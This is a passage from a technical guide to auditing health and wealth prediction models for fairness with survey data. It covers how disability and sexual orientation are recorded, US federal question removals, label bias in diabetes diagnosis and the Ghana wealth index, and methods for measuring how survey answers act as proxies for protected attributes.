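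Many US surveys, including the American Community Survey (ACS), instead have six yes-or-no questions about "serious difficulty" or "difficulty". Some respondents to the 2011 and 2012 rounds of the NHIS answered both these questions and the Washington Group ones. *Counting disability in the National Health Interview Survey and its consequence* (Landes, Swenor and Vaitsiakhovich, 2023) compares the two sets for 24,694 adults. On the five topics that both sets cover, the disability rate was 17.0% with the ACS questions and 8.1% with the Washington Group ones.

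The Washington Group questions missed more than half of the people the ACS questions counted as disabled. They identified 75% of people with three or more difficulties but only 29% of people with one. In total, 18.2% of adults reported a disability on at least one of the two sets of questions. If an auditor uses the Washington Group definition, about one in nine people in the "non-disabled" comparison group will have reported a disability on the ACS questions. An auditor with the microdata can lower the Washington Group threshold to "some difficulty" and see whether the conclusion changes.

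Neither set covers everyone US law protects. Since 2008, the Americans with Disabilities Act has also covered conditions that limit major bodily functions, such as cancer and diabetes. *Federal Surveys Undercount People with Disabilities* (2026), by an economist at the Social Security Administration, finds that only 34% of working-age adults who have ever had cancer, diabetes or epilepsy answer yes to any of the ACS questions. Adding these three conditions and major depression would raise the estimated disability rate at ages 18–64 from 11% to about 27%.

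Under that broader definition, everyone with diabetes would count as disabled. The non-disabled group would then contain no cases, so an auditor could not compare how well a model detects diabetes in the two groups. The auditor would have to leave the condition that the model predicts out of the definition of disability.

### How recording errors affect an audit

Some people hide a protected attribute, especially if an interviewer or a relative can hear the answer. Suppose 5% of adults are gay or bisexual and 40% of them say they are straight. They would make up only about 2% of the recorded straight group, so they would barely change its results. The more serious problem is that an audit's results for gay and bisexual people would describe only those who are open about their orientation, and they may differ from those who aren't, for example in how willingly they see a doctor.

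For small groups, careless answers can distort an audit more than concealment does. Suppose that 1% of straight adults also tick the wrong box. They make up 0.95% of all adults, while the gay and bisexual people who answered truthfully make up 3%, so 24% of the people recorded as gay or bisexual are actually straight. Suppose also that an illness is equally common in both groups, and a model detects it in 80% of ill straight people and 60% of ill gay and bisexual people. The measured detection rate for the recorded group will be about 65%, so the gap will appear to be about 15 percentage points instead of 20.

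Stand-in respondents are another source of error. A DHS household member may not know that a relative is losing their hearing, or may not want to mention a child's epilepsy. The NHIS allows a stand-in only when the selected adult is unable to answer. Landes and colleagues found that, among people identified as disabled by the ACS questions, those with a stand-in were more likely to be identified by the Washington Group questions too. They may be more severely disabled, or stand-ins may judge difficulties differently, and the data can't separate the two explanations. The 2028 draft has no instruction on whether a stand-in should skip the question about sexual orientation.

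The NHIS leaves out people in institutions. According to *Disabilities and Health Factors That Affect Travel*, a special supplement in 1994–95 gave an estimate of about 42 million disabled American adults, excluding those in long-term care facilities and prisons. Survey weights can't correct for this, because the sample contains no nursing-home residents to weight more heavily. For the same reason, the data can't be used to test whether a model works in nursing homes.

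A correctly recorded group may still be too small to measure a model's performance precisely. Suppose 40,000 adults take part in a survey, 1% of them belong to a minority, and 12% of that minority have diabetes. The file then contains 48 people from the minority with diabetes. If the model detects 75% of them and the design effect is 2, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%. Combining four years of data would roughly halve the interval's width, but only if the question used to record minority status stayed the same throughout.

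### Questions removed since January 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump signed an executive order under which the federal government does not recognise transgender, nonbinary or intersex identities. OMB then told agencies to make their policies and programmes comply with the order.

*Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections* (Bouton and Redfield, 2026), written for the Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that about 360 federal collections had lost at least one question or answer option on sexual orientation or gender identity by late January 2026. These include 36 national surveys, as well as administrative forms and programme evaluations. For 16 of the collections, Bouton and Redfield inferred the removal from changes such as altered published results, but they consider the total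 conservative.

Gender identity accounts for 338 of the collections, 194 with one-step questions and 144 with two-step ones. Fifty collections, some of which are also among the 338, lost or reduced a question about respondents' own sexual orientation, although the order did not require these changes. One of the 50 is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Officials kept the question in the National Youth Tobacco Survey but replaced its seven answers with two, "Straight or heterosexual" and "Not heterosexual". Researchers can no longer separate bisexual teenagers from gay ones, and a teenager who is unsure has no suitable answer.

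Agencies made about 300 of the changes through "non-substantive change requests" to OMB. Only 34 collections changed through the formal process that invites public comment.

On 5 October 2026, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker*, which covers subjects from health to energy, had 375 entries, of which only 38 were complete datasets. A developer who checks only whether a survey still exists could therefore miss the loss of a column.

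### The plan for the 2028 NHIS

The NHIS redesign has different causes. CDC's *2028 NHIS Questionnaire Redesign* (2026) explains that the survey has become more expensive, households are harder to reach, and the agency wants a design it can adapt more easily. Households would first be invited to answer online or on paper, and interviewers would visit some of those that didn't respond. Stephen Blumberg, who oversees the survey, told AP that neither the health department nor OMB had ordered the redesign. He also cited tighter budgets, a shortage of interviewers after a federal hiring freeze, and changes to the Census Bureau's computer systems.

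Blumberg expects the adult questionnaire to shrink from 490 health questions to between 200 and 225. CDC's *Proposed Data Collection Submitted for Public Comment and Recommendations* (2026) gives an average interview length of 56 minutes in 2027 and 35 minutes from 2028. The expected number of adult respondents rises from 33,000 to 40,000, which would help audits of small groups if the questionnaire still identifies them.

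AP lists memory and difficulty walking among the topics proposed for removal, but NCHS's August draft, *Redesigned National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) 2028 Adult Questionnaire Draft* (2026), has one question on each. The draft includes all six Washington Group questions on disability, plus others about errands, social activities and work. It lacks the more detailed questions, such as whether a person uses a cane or wheelchair.

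Critics told AP that as many as a quarter of wheelchair users, and more than a third of blind or deaf people, could count as non-disabled under the shorter draft survey. For example, a wheelchair user who gets around well might report only "some difficulty" and so count as non-disabled. Analysts can identify such people from the current survey's questions about equipment, but not from the draft.

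The draft keeps the questions on sexual orientation, race and Hispanic origin and has no question on gender identity. The change of method could also affect the answers, because people may reveal more on a private web form than to an interviewer, or less on a paper form that their family can read. A jump between 2027 and 2028 in the share of adults recorded as gay or disabled therefore might not reflect a real change in the population. Public comments closed on 20 October 2026, and CDC plans to submit a revised questionnaire to OMB in 2027.

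### The proposal to drop race from the census

Agencies are also starting to remove race and ethnicity questions from some collections, for reasons that include legal interpretation, paperwork and changed priorities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The largest proposal concerns the 2030 census. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that the census exists to divide seats in Congress among the states. The bureau says the count should therefore be "colorblind", and that questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" could distort it.

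Trump officials have proposed changes to the census that would stop it gathering race and ethnicity data and exclude many immigrants from the count. Schneider (2026), in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered*, calls the changes a dramatic break with past practice. NPR (2026), in *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*, expects legal challenges. The Latino civil rights organisation MALDEF (2026) has asked the bureau to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would worsen the undercount of Latinos and make them less visible.

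The Federation of American Scientists objects that health statistics need the census totals. In 2023 about 85,000 black and 520,000 white Americans died of heart disease. The death rate is 21% higher among black Americans, but the counts show this only when divided by the size of each population.

Statisticians use the same totals to weight health surveys. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of the population but its members are half as likely as others to respond. They will be about 5% of the sample. If 30% of the minority and 10% of everyone else have a disease, the true prevalence is 12%, but the survey estimate will be about 11%. With a census count by race, statisticians can give the minority's respondents more weight and recover the 12%. Without that count, they would need another source for the group's size.

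### What remains when a question is gone

Deleting the column for a protected attribute leaves its proxies in the file. For example, the insurance question in the 2028 NHIS draft lists the Indian Health Service, which serves American Indians and Alaska Natives, and Medicare, which people under 65 can get only because of a disability or serious illness. The household form records everyone's sex, and the adult form asks whether the respondent lives with a partner. If a household consists of two men and one of them says yes, they are almost certainly a couple.

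In their review of federal removals, Bouton and Redfield found that no collection had dropped a question about same-sex partnership. A model trained on such data would still have that proxy for sexual orientation, but an auditor would have no direct record of orientation to compare it with.

Losing the group column can hide a large gap in a model's performance. Suppose a model detects an illness in 80% of cases in the majority and 60% in a minority that accounts for a tenth of all cases. An auditor without the group column sees only the overall figure of 78%, which looks fine. Andrus and Villeneuve describe a similar failure early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many US states and localities did not record patients' race. The greater danger to black, Indigenous and Latino communities remained largely hidden until the data improved.

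### The case against collecting the data

The strongest reason not to ask about a protected attribute is respondents' physical safety. Rwanda's identity cards show what can happen when a later government or militia uses a record of ethnicity against the people in it. A column for sexual orientation would carry a similar risk in countries that punish homosexuality, including some that the DHS surveys. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that removing names gives weak protection.

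They also describe data being used in ways nobody had planned. In 2019 the US government built a tool from demographic and criminal records to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and plan their rehabilitation. In 2020 the prison service began using it to choose whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. Fear of such uses can make data less complete. When users learned that the dating app Grindr had shared their HIV status with analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it.

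Categories can cause harm too. A form with only "male" and "female" misdescribes some people and removes them from any later analysis. Andrus and Villeneuve add that collecting more data does not by itself make a system fairer, and that interviews with a few affected people can sometimes reveal unequal treatment without a new database. They want affected communities to help decide what happens to demographic data, but they don't conclude that organisations should never collect it.

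The strength of these arguments depends on the attribute and the country. Recording that someone is female adds almost no danger, since neighbours already know it, but in some countries a record that someone is gay could lead to prison. In the second case, the risk to respondents can reasonably outweigh the value of an audit. Leaving out the question still protects people only partly if the household list shows who lives with whom.

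Survey agencies can restrict access to a sensitive column instead of publishing or deleting it. NCHS already keeps some sensitive variables out of its public files and lets approved researchers analyse them in secure data centres. An auditor could use the same arrangement to check a model whose developer never sees the protected attribute. This protects respondents from people who download the public files but not from the government that holds the data, so it suits countries where people have good reason to trust that government. Elsewhere, auditors may have to rely on estimates of group membership, which introduce errors and privacy risks.

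## Checking whether the outcome means the same thing in every group

An audit can mislead even when the survey recorded every protected attribute correctly. Auditors compare a model's predictions with the outcome label, which may reflect one group's health more accurately than another's. This is called label bias. A model can predict a biased label well for every group and still misjudge who is ill.

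Write R for the model's prediction, Y for the label and H for actual health. The model treats groups A and B alike on its label if people with the same prediction have the same average label:

E[Y | R, A] = E[Y | R, B]

where E stands for an average. A health worker needs this to hold for H, not Y. If Y captures H less completely in one group, the equation can hold for the label and fail for health.

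### Cost in place of illness

The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared its scores with the records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019). The algorithm did not receive patients' race. It predicted their medical costs for the next year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

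The cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate forecast of cost ranked them below equally ill white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

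### What a question about diagnosis misses

Survey labels can have the same defect. NHANES interviewers ask whether people have "ever been told by a doctor or health professional" that they have diabetes, other than during pregnancy. Some participants also give blood after fasting. *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) counts people as undiagnosed if they report no diagnosis but have fasting glucose of at least 126 mg/dL or haemoglobin A1c of at least 6.5%. A1c reflects average blood sugar over about three months. In 2021–23, 11.3% of adults had diagnosed diabetes and 4.5% had undiagnosed diabetes, so a label based only on the interview question would miss more than a quarter of cases.

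CDC's *National Diabetes Statistics Report* shows that the proportion of diabetes cases that are undiagnosed differs between groups. If a quarter of cases were undiagnosed in every group, a model trained on diagnoses would underestimate everyone's risk by the same proportion and still rank people correctly. The first three columns below are the report's estimates for 2017 to March 2020, and the last is undiagnosed cases divided by all cases.

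| Group | Diagnosed | Undiagnosed | All diabetes | Share of cases undiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.0% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 20% |
| Black | 12.7% | 4.7% | 17.4% | 27% |
| Asian | 11.3% | 5.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 11.1% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 28% |

Diagnosed diabetes is about equally common among white, Asian and Hispanic adults, although diabetes itself is not. If nobody reports a diagnosis by mistake, a model that learns from diagnoses will predict

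predicted risk = true risk × share of cases diagnosed

If a white adult and an Asian adult each have a 20% chance of having diabetes, a model that can tell their groups apart, directly or through proxies, will give the white adult a predicted risk of 0.80 × 20% = 16% and the Asian adult 0.68 × 20% = 13.6%. A clinic that offers blood tests to everyone with a predicted risk above 15% will offer one only to the white adult. To reach that threshold, a white adult needs a true risk of about 19% and an Asian adult about 22%.

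These group differences are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for undiagnosed diabetes is 1.7% to 4.2% among white adults and 3.5% to 8.3% among Asian adults. Age does not seem to explain the pattern, since in CDC's age-adjusted figures about 21% of cases among white adults and 33% among Asian adults are undiagnosed.

An auditor could correct the predictions by dividing each one by the share of the group's cases that are diagnosed, but only if that share is the same for everyone in the group, which is unlikely. In Gwira and colleagues' figures, for example, about 33% of cases are undiagnosed among adults with obesity and 24% among those of normal weight or below.

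### Where diagnosis depends on wealth

The differences can be much larger in poorer countries. The 2011 Bangladesh DHS measured blood glucose, and *Socioeconomic Inequalities of Undiagnosed Diabetes in a Resource-Poor Setting* reports that 53% of the people with diabetes had not been diagnosed. The share was 75.9% in the poorest fifth and 36.0% in the richest. It was about twice as high among people without education as among those with higher education.

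Suppose a poor and a rich Bangladeshi each have a 10% chance of having diabetes. A model trained on diagnoses would estimate the risk at 2.4% for the poor person and 6.4% for the rich one. Developers often include the DHS wealth index as an input, so the model could easily learn that poverty protects against diabetes.

Testing the model against the same label would not expose the error. Suppose it flags 80% of diagnosed cases and 40% of undiagnosed ones among both the richest and the poorest. Its sensitivity measured against diagnoses is then 80% in both groups, but measured against all cases it is 66% among the richest (0.64 × 80% + 0.36 × 40%) and 50% among the poorest.

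Some differences in diagnosis have causes other than lack of care. Among the US adults studied by Gwira and colleagues, about 26% of diabetes cases were undiagnosed in people with a high-school education or less, compared with about 32% in people with a bachelor's degree. *Undiagnosed diabetes mellitus among older adults*, which covers people aged 50 and over in 11 European countries and Israel, reports that 24% of cases were undiagnosed in Estonia and 42% in Switzerland, a much richer country. Doctors may test less often where diabetes is less common, as it is in Switzerland.

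Studies also differ in which quantity they report. *Detecting type 2 diabetes and prediabetes among asymptomatic adults* finds that Americans with health insurance and higher incomes have lower odds of undiagnosed diabetes. This could be because they are diagnosed sooner or because fewer of them have diabetes. Only the share of diabetes cases that are undiagnosed measures the distortion in the label.

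The distortion can reverse direction for a related condition. Prediabetes is blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes. According to CDC, 30% of Asian adults with prediabetes knew they had it, compared with 17% of white adults, although the confidence intervals overlap. A correction developed for one label therefore can't be assumed to work for another.

Diagnosis also becomes more complete over time. *Diabetes prevalence and management patterns in US adults, 2001–2023* reports that diagnosed diabetes rose from 6.5% to 10.8% of adults, while undiagnosed diabetes stayed at a little over 4%. The diagnosed share of cases therefore rose from about 60% to 72%. A developer who merges old and new survey rounds would be treating answers with slightly different meanings as the same.

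### Why a blood test is not always a better label

Blood tests detect diabetes that doctors have missed but, like blood pressure readings, can miss people whose treatment is working. CDC reports that about a third of adults with diagnosed diabetes have an A1c below 6.5%. A label based only on A1c would count these adults as healthy, and they are probably concentrated in groups with good care. Researchers therefore usually count people as diabetic if they report a diagnosis in the interview or their blood test indicates diabetes.

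In *Using Machine Learning Techniques to Identify Key Risk Factors for Diabetes*, Adler (2021) used this combined label for NHANES data from 2011–18. Of 2,084 people with diabetes, 598 were undiagnosed. Adler also trained separate models to detect undiagnosed diabetes and left out everyone with a diagnosis, so that the models would not learn what leads people to get diagnosed. Using the measured label reduced the file from 39,156 records to 10,329, largely because NHANES does laboratory work on only some participants.

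Adler removed glucose and A1c from the inputs because they define the label. One of the strongest remaining predictors was blood osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood. Glucose is one of those particles, so the inputs probably still contained part of the label. This can make a model look accurate in testing even though it would be of little use to a clinic that has not yet taken blood.

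The choice of test also matters. *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy* studied 10,416 NHANES participants with no history of diabetes. Glucose tests, taken after fasting or two hours after a sugary drink, identified diabetes in 5.70% of them, and A1c identified it in 1.75%. A1c detected about a quarter of the cases that the glucose tests found. A1c also depends on how long red blood cells survive, so sickle cell trait, which is most common in people of African descent, can lower the reading for a given blood sugar level.

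*Use of Automated Machine Learning to Detect Undiagnosed Diabetes in US Adults* uses NHANES data from 1999 to 2020 and counts a person as a case if any of the three tests is positive. NHANES offered the two-hour test only from 2005 to 2016, so someone whose diabetes would show up only on that test would count as a case in 2010 and as healthy in 2018.

Sometimes the formula that turns a measurement into a diagnosis includes the protected attribute. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. An equation published in 2009 gave black patients a higher estimate than others with the same creatinine, age and sex, and a 2021 version dropped race. The CDC applied both equations to the same NHANES data. With the older equation, 19.0% of the black adults analysed had moderate to severe kidney disease, compared with 20.7% of the white adults. With the newer one, the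 figures were 23.1% and 17.2%. A model trained on labels from the older equation would tend to predict less kidney disease in black patients than the newer equation indicates.

### Wealth as a label: the Ghana study

Many surveys provide no second measure to check a label against, as with the DHS wealth index. Governments and aid organisations use wealth estimates to decide where to direct help. If the index overstates one group's wealth and they rely on a model that predicts the index accurately, they will direct too little help to that group.

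AidData, a research lab at the American university William & Mary, studied this with the Ghana Center for Democratic Development (CDD-Ghana) in *Evaluating Gender Bias in AI Applications Using Household Survey Data* (Goodman, Nolan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used data on 11,835 households in 427 clusters from the 2014 Ghana DHS. They averaged the wealth index within each cluster and trained models to predict the average from map and satellite data, including roads, buildings, night-time lights, population, land cover and travel time to the nearest city. Because the DHS shifts the published locations, each input describes a circle around the cluster with a radius of 2 km in towns and 5 km in the countryside.

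The models were random forests, which average the predictions of several hundred decision trees. Each tree splits the clusters repeatedly by questions such as whether the area is brightly lit at night. Goodman and colleagues measured accuracy with R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − f)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is a cluster's wealth, f the prediction and ȳ the average wealth of all clusters. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for every cluster. Separate models for each group had a median R² of about 0.79 for male-headed households and 0.72 for female-headed ones. The gap persisted across model settings and sets of inputs.

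### Did smaller samples cause the gap?

The survey included 8,008 male-headed households and 3,827 female-headed ones, or about 19 and 9 per cluster. The label for female-headed households is noisier because it averages fewer households. This noise lowers R² because no model can predict chance variation, but it does not push the label in one direction the way underdiagnosis does.

Goodman and colleagues tested whether sample size explained the gap in accuracy between male- and female-headed households. They randomly dropped households until each cluster had equal numbers of both. Accuracy fell for both groups, more so for male-headed households, and the gap narrowed but did not close. They also took all households together and cut the average cluster size from about 28 households to 19 and then to nine. Accuracy fell slightly at 19 and much more at nine. Sample size therefore explains only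 part of the gap.

R² also depends on how much wealth varies within each group. Suppose both models have an average squared error of 21. If the variance of cluster wealth is 100 among male-headed households and 75 among female-headed ones, R² is 0.79 for male-headed households and 0.72 for female-headed ones, despite the equal error. Equalising the number of households does not rule out this explanation for a gap in R². An auditor should compare the size of the errors as well as R².

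Goodman and colleagues also tested each model on the other group. The model trained on male-headed households scored 0.974 on its own group and 0.881 on female-headed households. The model trained on female-headed households scored 0.958 on its own group and 0.829 on male-headed households. Goodman and colleagues warn that these scores don't measure real accuracy because the training and test data overlap. A model could learn a village's wealth from its male-headed households and then apply it to female-headed households in the same village, which have identical map data. This overlap explains why the new scores are so much higher than 0.79 and 0.72, and the researchers don't treat the new scores as robust evidence of bias.

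### Rebuilding the wealth index

The DHS computes the index with principal component analysis, which weights each asset so that the weighted total varies as much as possible between households. An asset that almost everyone or almost no one owns gets little weight. About two-thirds of Ghana's surveyed households are male-headed, so their possessions influence the weights more.

Goodman and colleagues first reproduced the official index, placing 93.7% of households in the same fifth of the wealth ranking. They then rebuilt it from female-headed households alone. The weight for a bicycle fell almost to zero, while the weights for radios and mobile phones rose. Of 3,803 female-headed households, 942 (25%) moved to a poorer fifth and 157 (4%) to a richer one. When they rebuilt the index from male-headed households, fewer households moved, and most of those moved to a richer fifth.

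Much of this result may come from how the fifths were defined, so it may be weaker evidence than it looks that the official index overstates the wealth of female-headed households. The index for all households put 462 female-headed households in the poorest fifth, while the rebuilt index put 922 there. Judging by the totals, Goodman and colleagues appear to have divided the female-headed households alone into new fifths. If so, about 460 households had to enter the poorest fifth even if no household's rank changed. Repeating this calculation for the other fifths accounts for 937 of the 1,099 moves in both directions.

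A comparison with the International Wealth Index is more informative, because it appears to rank all households together. That index uses the same 12 items and weights in every country. It put 35% of female-headed households in a poorer fifth than the DHS index did and 17% in a richer one. For male-headed households, the figures were 24% and 29%. However, one of the 12 items is a bicycle, which 39% of male-headed and 12% of female-headed households own, so this index may have a gender bias of its own. Goodman and colleagues conclude that they can't tell which index is more accurate without a "ground truth". Detailed records of each household's consumption could provide one.

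### Can a household have a gender?

Most households include both men and women, and the DHS records most possessions for the household as a whole. Classifying households by their head leaves out women who live in male-headed ones. It can also misrepresent who provides for the household, for instance if an elderly man is the recorded head but his daughters earn the income.

Goodman and colleagues therefore tried other definitions. They counted a household as female only if no adult man lived there. This removed the ambiguity but left only 3,000 households, which are less typical of how Ghanaian women live. The model for this group was slightly less accurate than the one for female-headed households. They also classified households by possessions that men or women more often own or control. One version counted 6,661 households as female and 5,174 as male, and the male model still performed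 better. But these possessions are also part of the wealth index, so this method groups households partly by the label.

The study therefore shows that models predict the DHS wealth index less well for female-headed households in Ghana, but not that the models or the index underestimate women's poverty. Testing that would require surveys to record who owns what within each household.

### A checklist for judging a label

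1. State the decision that the model will inform. Would a perfect prediction of the label lead to the right decision for every group?
2. List the steps between having the condition and receiving the label, such as seeing a doctor, getting a test, remembering the result and telling an interviewer. Look for steps at which one group is more likely to drop out.
3. Find a second measure, even if it covers only some respondents. Use it to estimate the share of true cases that the label captures in each group, with survey weights and confidence intervals.
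4. Check that every group and survey round had the same tests, thresholds and formulas.
5. Remove inputs that define the label or contain part of it.
6. Compare the amount of random error in the label across groups, including the number of people or households behind any average.
7. Retrain the model on another reasonable label and see who enters or leaves the highest-risk group.
8. If there is no second measure, calculate how unequal the recording would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 6% for poor people and 8% for rich people. If the diagnosed share of cases among the poor is less than three-quarters of the share among the rich, the poor actually have the higher risk. In Bangladesh in 2011, it was less than two-fifths.

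## Finding the survey answers that reveal a protected attribute

An auditor can measure how much the remaining answers reveal about a deleted protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, by training a second model to predict it from the health model's inputs. If the second model succeeds, the health model could use the same information. Finding out whether it does requires testing the health model itself.

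### Predicting the attribute from the other inputs

1. Take the health model's inputs and remove only the protected attribute. Keep the blanks, because an empty cell under a question about pregnancy usually means that the respondent is a man.
2. Assign whole clusters to the training or the test data, as for the health model.
3. Train several kinds of model, including a flexible one such as boosted trees, which can detect combinations of answers.
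4. Measure performance on the unseen clusters, with survey weights and a confidence interval that respects the clustering.

Plain accuracy is a poor measure here. About 32% of the households in the 2014 Ghana DHS have a female head, so a model that guesses "male" every time is right for 68% of them without learning anything. The balanced error rate avoids this problem by averaging the two groups' error rates:

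BER = (share of group A misclassified + share of group B misclassified) / 2

Guessing "male" every time gives (100% + 0%) / 2, or 0.5, which is the score of a useless model. A perfect model scores 0. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is instead higher for better models, rising from 0.5 for a useless model to 1 for a perfect one.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, used this AUC to compare seven datasets. It was 0.93 for sex in Adult, a widely used US census dataset, but only 0.68 for ethnicity in a dataset from the American Community Survey. They then biased the training labels by changing one in five of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable. In Adult, the gap between men and women in the share of favourable cases the model classified correctly rose from 8 to 21 percentage points, while the gap between ethnic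 groups in the American Community Survey dataset stayed at 5 points.

Strong proxies therefore make a biased label more dangerous. Without them, a model has to spread the label's error over everyone.

To find which columns reveal the attribute, Ceccon and colleagues removed the column most correlated with it, retrained the second model, and repeated this until the model did no better than chance. The number of columns removed shows how widely the information is spread. Removing them all from the health model is rarely a good solution because it can drastically reduce the usefulness of the data, as Le Quy, Roy and colleagues warn in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*.

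A model's failure to predict a protected attribute does not prove that the inputs are safe, because another model might predict it well. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in vital signs*, tried to tell black from white patients in US intensive care using heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. With all of these inputs, boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.74 and logistic regression only 0.61, but logistic regression reached 0.72 without blood pressure. An auditor who ran only the first logistic regression would have underestimated how much the data reveal.

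### Where the test comes from

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed the test as a way to check a decision-maker whose algorithm is secret. They started from the 80% rule, a guideline of US employment regulators. Under this rule, a selection process has disparate impact if it selects a minority at no more than 80% of the rate for the majority.

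Suppose a programme selects a share s₀ of the minority and s₁ of the majority. Anyone can turn its decisions into guesses about group membership by guessing "majority" for each person selected and "minority" for everyone else. These guesses are wrong for s₀ of the minority and 1 − s₁ of the majority, so

BER = (s₀ + 1 − s₁) / 2

At the limit of the 80% rule, s₁ = s₀ / 0.8, and the formula becomes

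BER = 1/2 − s₀/8

If the programme selects 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, for example, the BER is 0.45. An auditor can reverse the argument without seeing the selection rule. If even the best possible model has a BER above 0.45, no rule based on the same inputs can select 40% of the minority and still break the 80% rule.

This guarantee is weak for health programmes, because most select few people. A programme that selects 5% of the majority and 1% of the minority has a fivefold gap, but its balanced error rate is 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) makes the general point that a high balanced error rate does not by itself rule out disparate impact. The auditor also needs the error rates for each group.

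### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an input X and a protected attribute A, it is

I(X; A) = Σ P(x, a) × log₂ [P(x, a) / (P(x) × P(a))]

where the sum covers every combination of values. The result is 0 if the two variables are unrelated. Dividing it by the uncertainty in A alone gives the share of that uncertainty which X removes. In Ghana, the sex of the household head has an uncertainty of about 0.91 bits. Knowing whether the household owns a bicycle removes about 0.06 bits, or 6.5%.

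Unlike a correlation, mutual information can detect a relationship of any shape, and it works for attributes with many unordered categories, such as ethnicity. But it is hard to calculate for many inputs together. Twenty yes-or-no answers have more than a million possible combinations, and the Ghana survey has 11,835 households, so most combinations would never occur. Auditors therefore tend to calculate it for one variable at a time and use a trained model to assess all the inputs together.

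### Why checking one variable at a time fails

Developers often screen inputs individually and drop those closely related to the protected attribute. Osagie, Ayo-Ogbor and Balasundaram (2026), in *A Fairness-Aware Machine Learning Framework for Sexual and Reproductive Health*, did this with 2.1 million records from English sexual-health services. For two of their three models, their rule was to remove any input whose correlation with ethnicity was above 0.8 or below −0.8. They do not say which inputs, if any, the rule removed.

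A correlation threshold of 0.8 is very lenient. If two groups are the same size and half of all people give a certain answer, a correlation of 0.8 means that 90% of one group and 10% of the other give it. An answer given by 85% and 15% would fall below the threshold, although it identifies a person's group correctly 85% of the time. Correlation is also a poor fit for this study's ethnicity variable, which had three groups (white, non-white and unknown), because the result depends on which number stands for which group.

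The study combined this screening with several other fairness measures, so its results don't show the effect of the screening alone. With all the measures in place, the ratio of the groups' selection rates fell in both models that used the screening, from 0.94 to 0.66 for the random forest and from 0.93 to 0.77 for boosted trees. Both final ratios are below the 80% rule's threshold of 0.8.

Household assets in Ghana show how much screening survey answers one at a time can miss. Goodman and colleagues give ownership rates for 3,827 female-headed and 8,008 male-headed households. For each asset, the table lists the answer, owning or not owning it, that is more common in female-headed households. The last column divides the first percentage by the second.

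| Answer | Female-headed | Male-headed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bicycle | 87.9% | 61.3% | 1.43 |
| No motorcycle | 96.6% | 83.3% | 1.16 |
| No bank account | 60.8% | 48.4% | 1.26 |
| No farm land | 63.6% | 49.2% | 1.29 |
| Cooks with charcoal | 39.0% | 25.7% | 1.52 |

Of these assets, the bicycle has the highest correlation with the sex of the household head, at 0.27. The other four have correlations between 0.12 and 0.19, so a developer using the 0.8 rule would keep all five.

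Bayes' rule combines the answers. It starts from the odds that a household has a female head before anyone looks at its possessions:

3,827 / 8,008 = 0.478

Each answer then multiplies the odds by its ratio. For a household that gives all five answers in the table, the new odds are

0.478 × 1.43 × 1.16 × 1.26 × 1.29 × 1.52 ≈ 1.96

A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 1.96 give a probability of 1.96 / 2.96, or about 66%. That is about twice the starting probability of 32%. The strongest single answer, cooking with charcoal, raises the probability only to 42%.

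For a household with a bicycle and a motorcycle, the ratios are 12.1 / 38.7 = 0.31 and 3.4 / 16.7 = 0.20. The odds of a female head fall to 0.478 × 0.31 × 0.20 ≈ 0.03, a probability of about 3%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the assets are independent within each group. Among female-headed households, for example, those with farm land would have to be no more likely than the rest to own a bicycle. Real assets violate this assumption. Farm land and bicycles are probably both more common in the countryside, and charcoal in towns, so all three answers partly indicate whether a household is rural or urban, and the calculation counts that information three times. The true figure could therefore be well below 66%. An auditor with the microdata can check by calculating the share of households giving all five answers that have a female head.

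Under the same assumption, the five answers together have an AUC of about 0.74, compared with 0.63 for the bicycle alone. The best simple rule is to guess that a woman heads the household if it has no bicycle and no motorcycle and gives at least one of the other three answers. This rule is wrong for about 22% of female-headed households and 41% of male-headed ones, which gives a BER of 0.32. A survey that asks about a hundred assets and living conditions would give a model many more weak clues to combine.

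Some combinations of survey answers reveal a protected attribute even when each answer alone gives no information about it. For example, the recorded sexes of two partners together show whether they are a same-sex couple. Screening answers one at a time cannot detect such combinations, however low the threshold for flagging an answer.

### Answers that reveal only a few people

A single average can also hide an answer that almost completely reveals a protected attribute for a small number of people. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated a group that made up 20% of a population and a yes-or-no question to which only 1% of people answered yes. In the strongest version, 92% of the people who answered yes belonged to the group. The answer's correlation with group membership was still only 0.19 and its AUC 0.51, because it gave little information about the other 99%.

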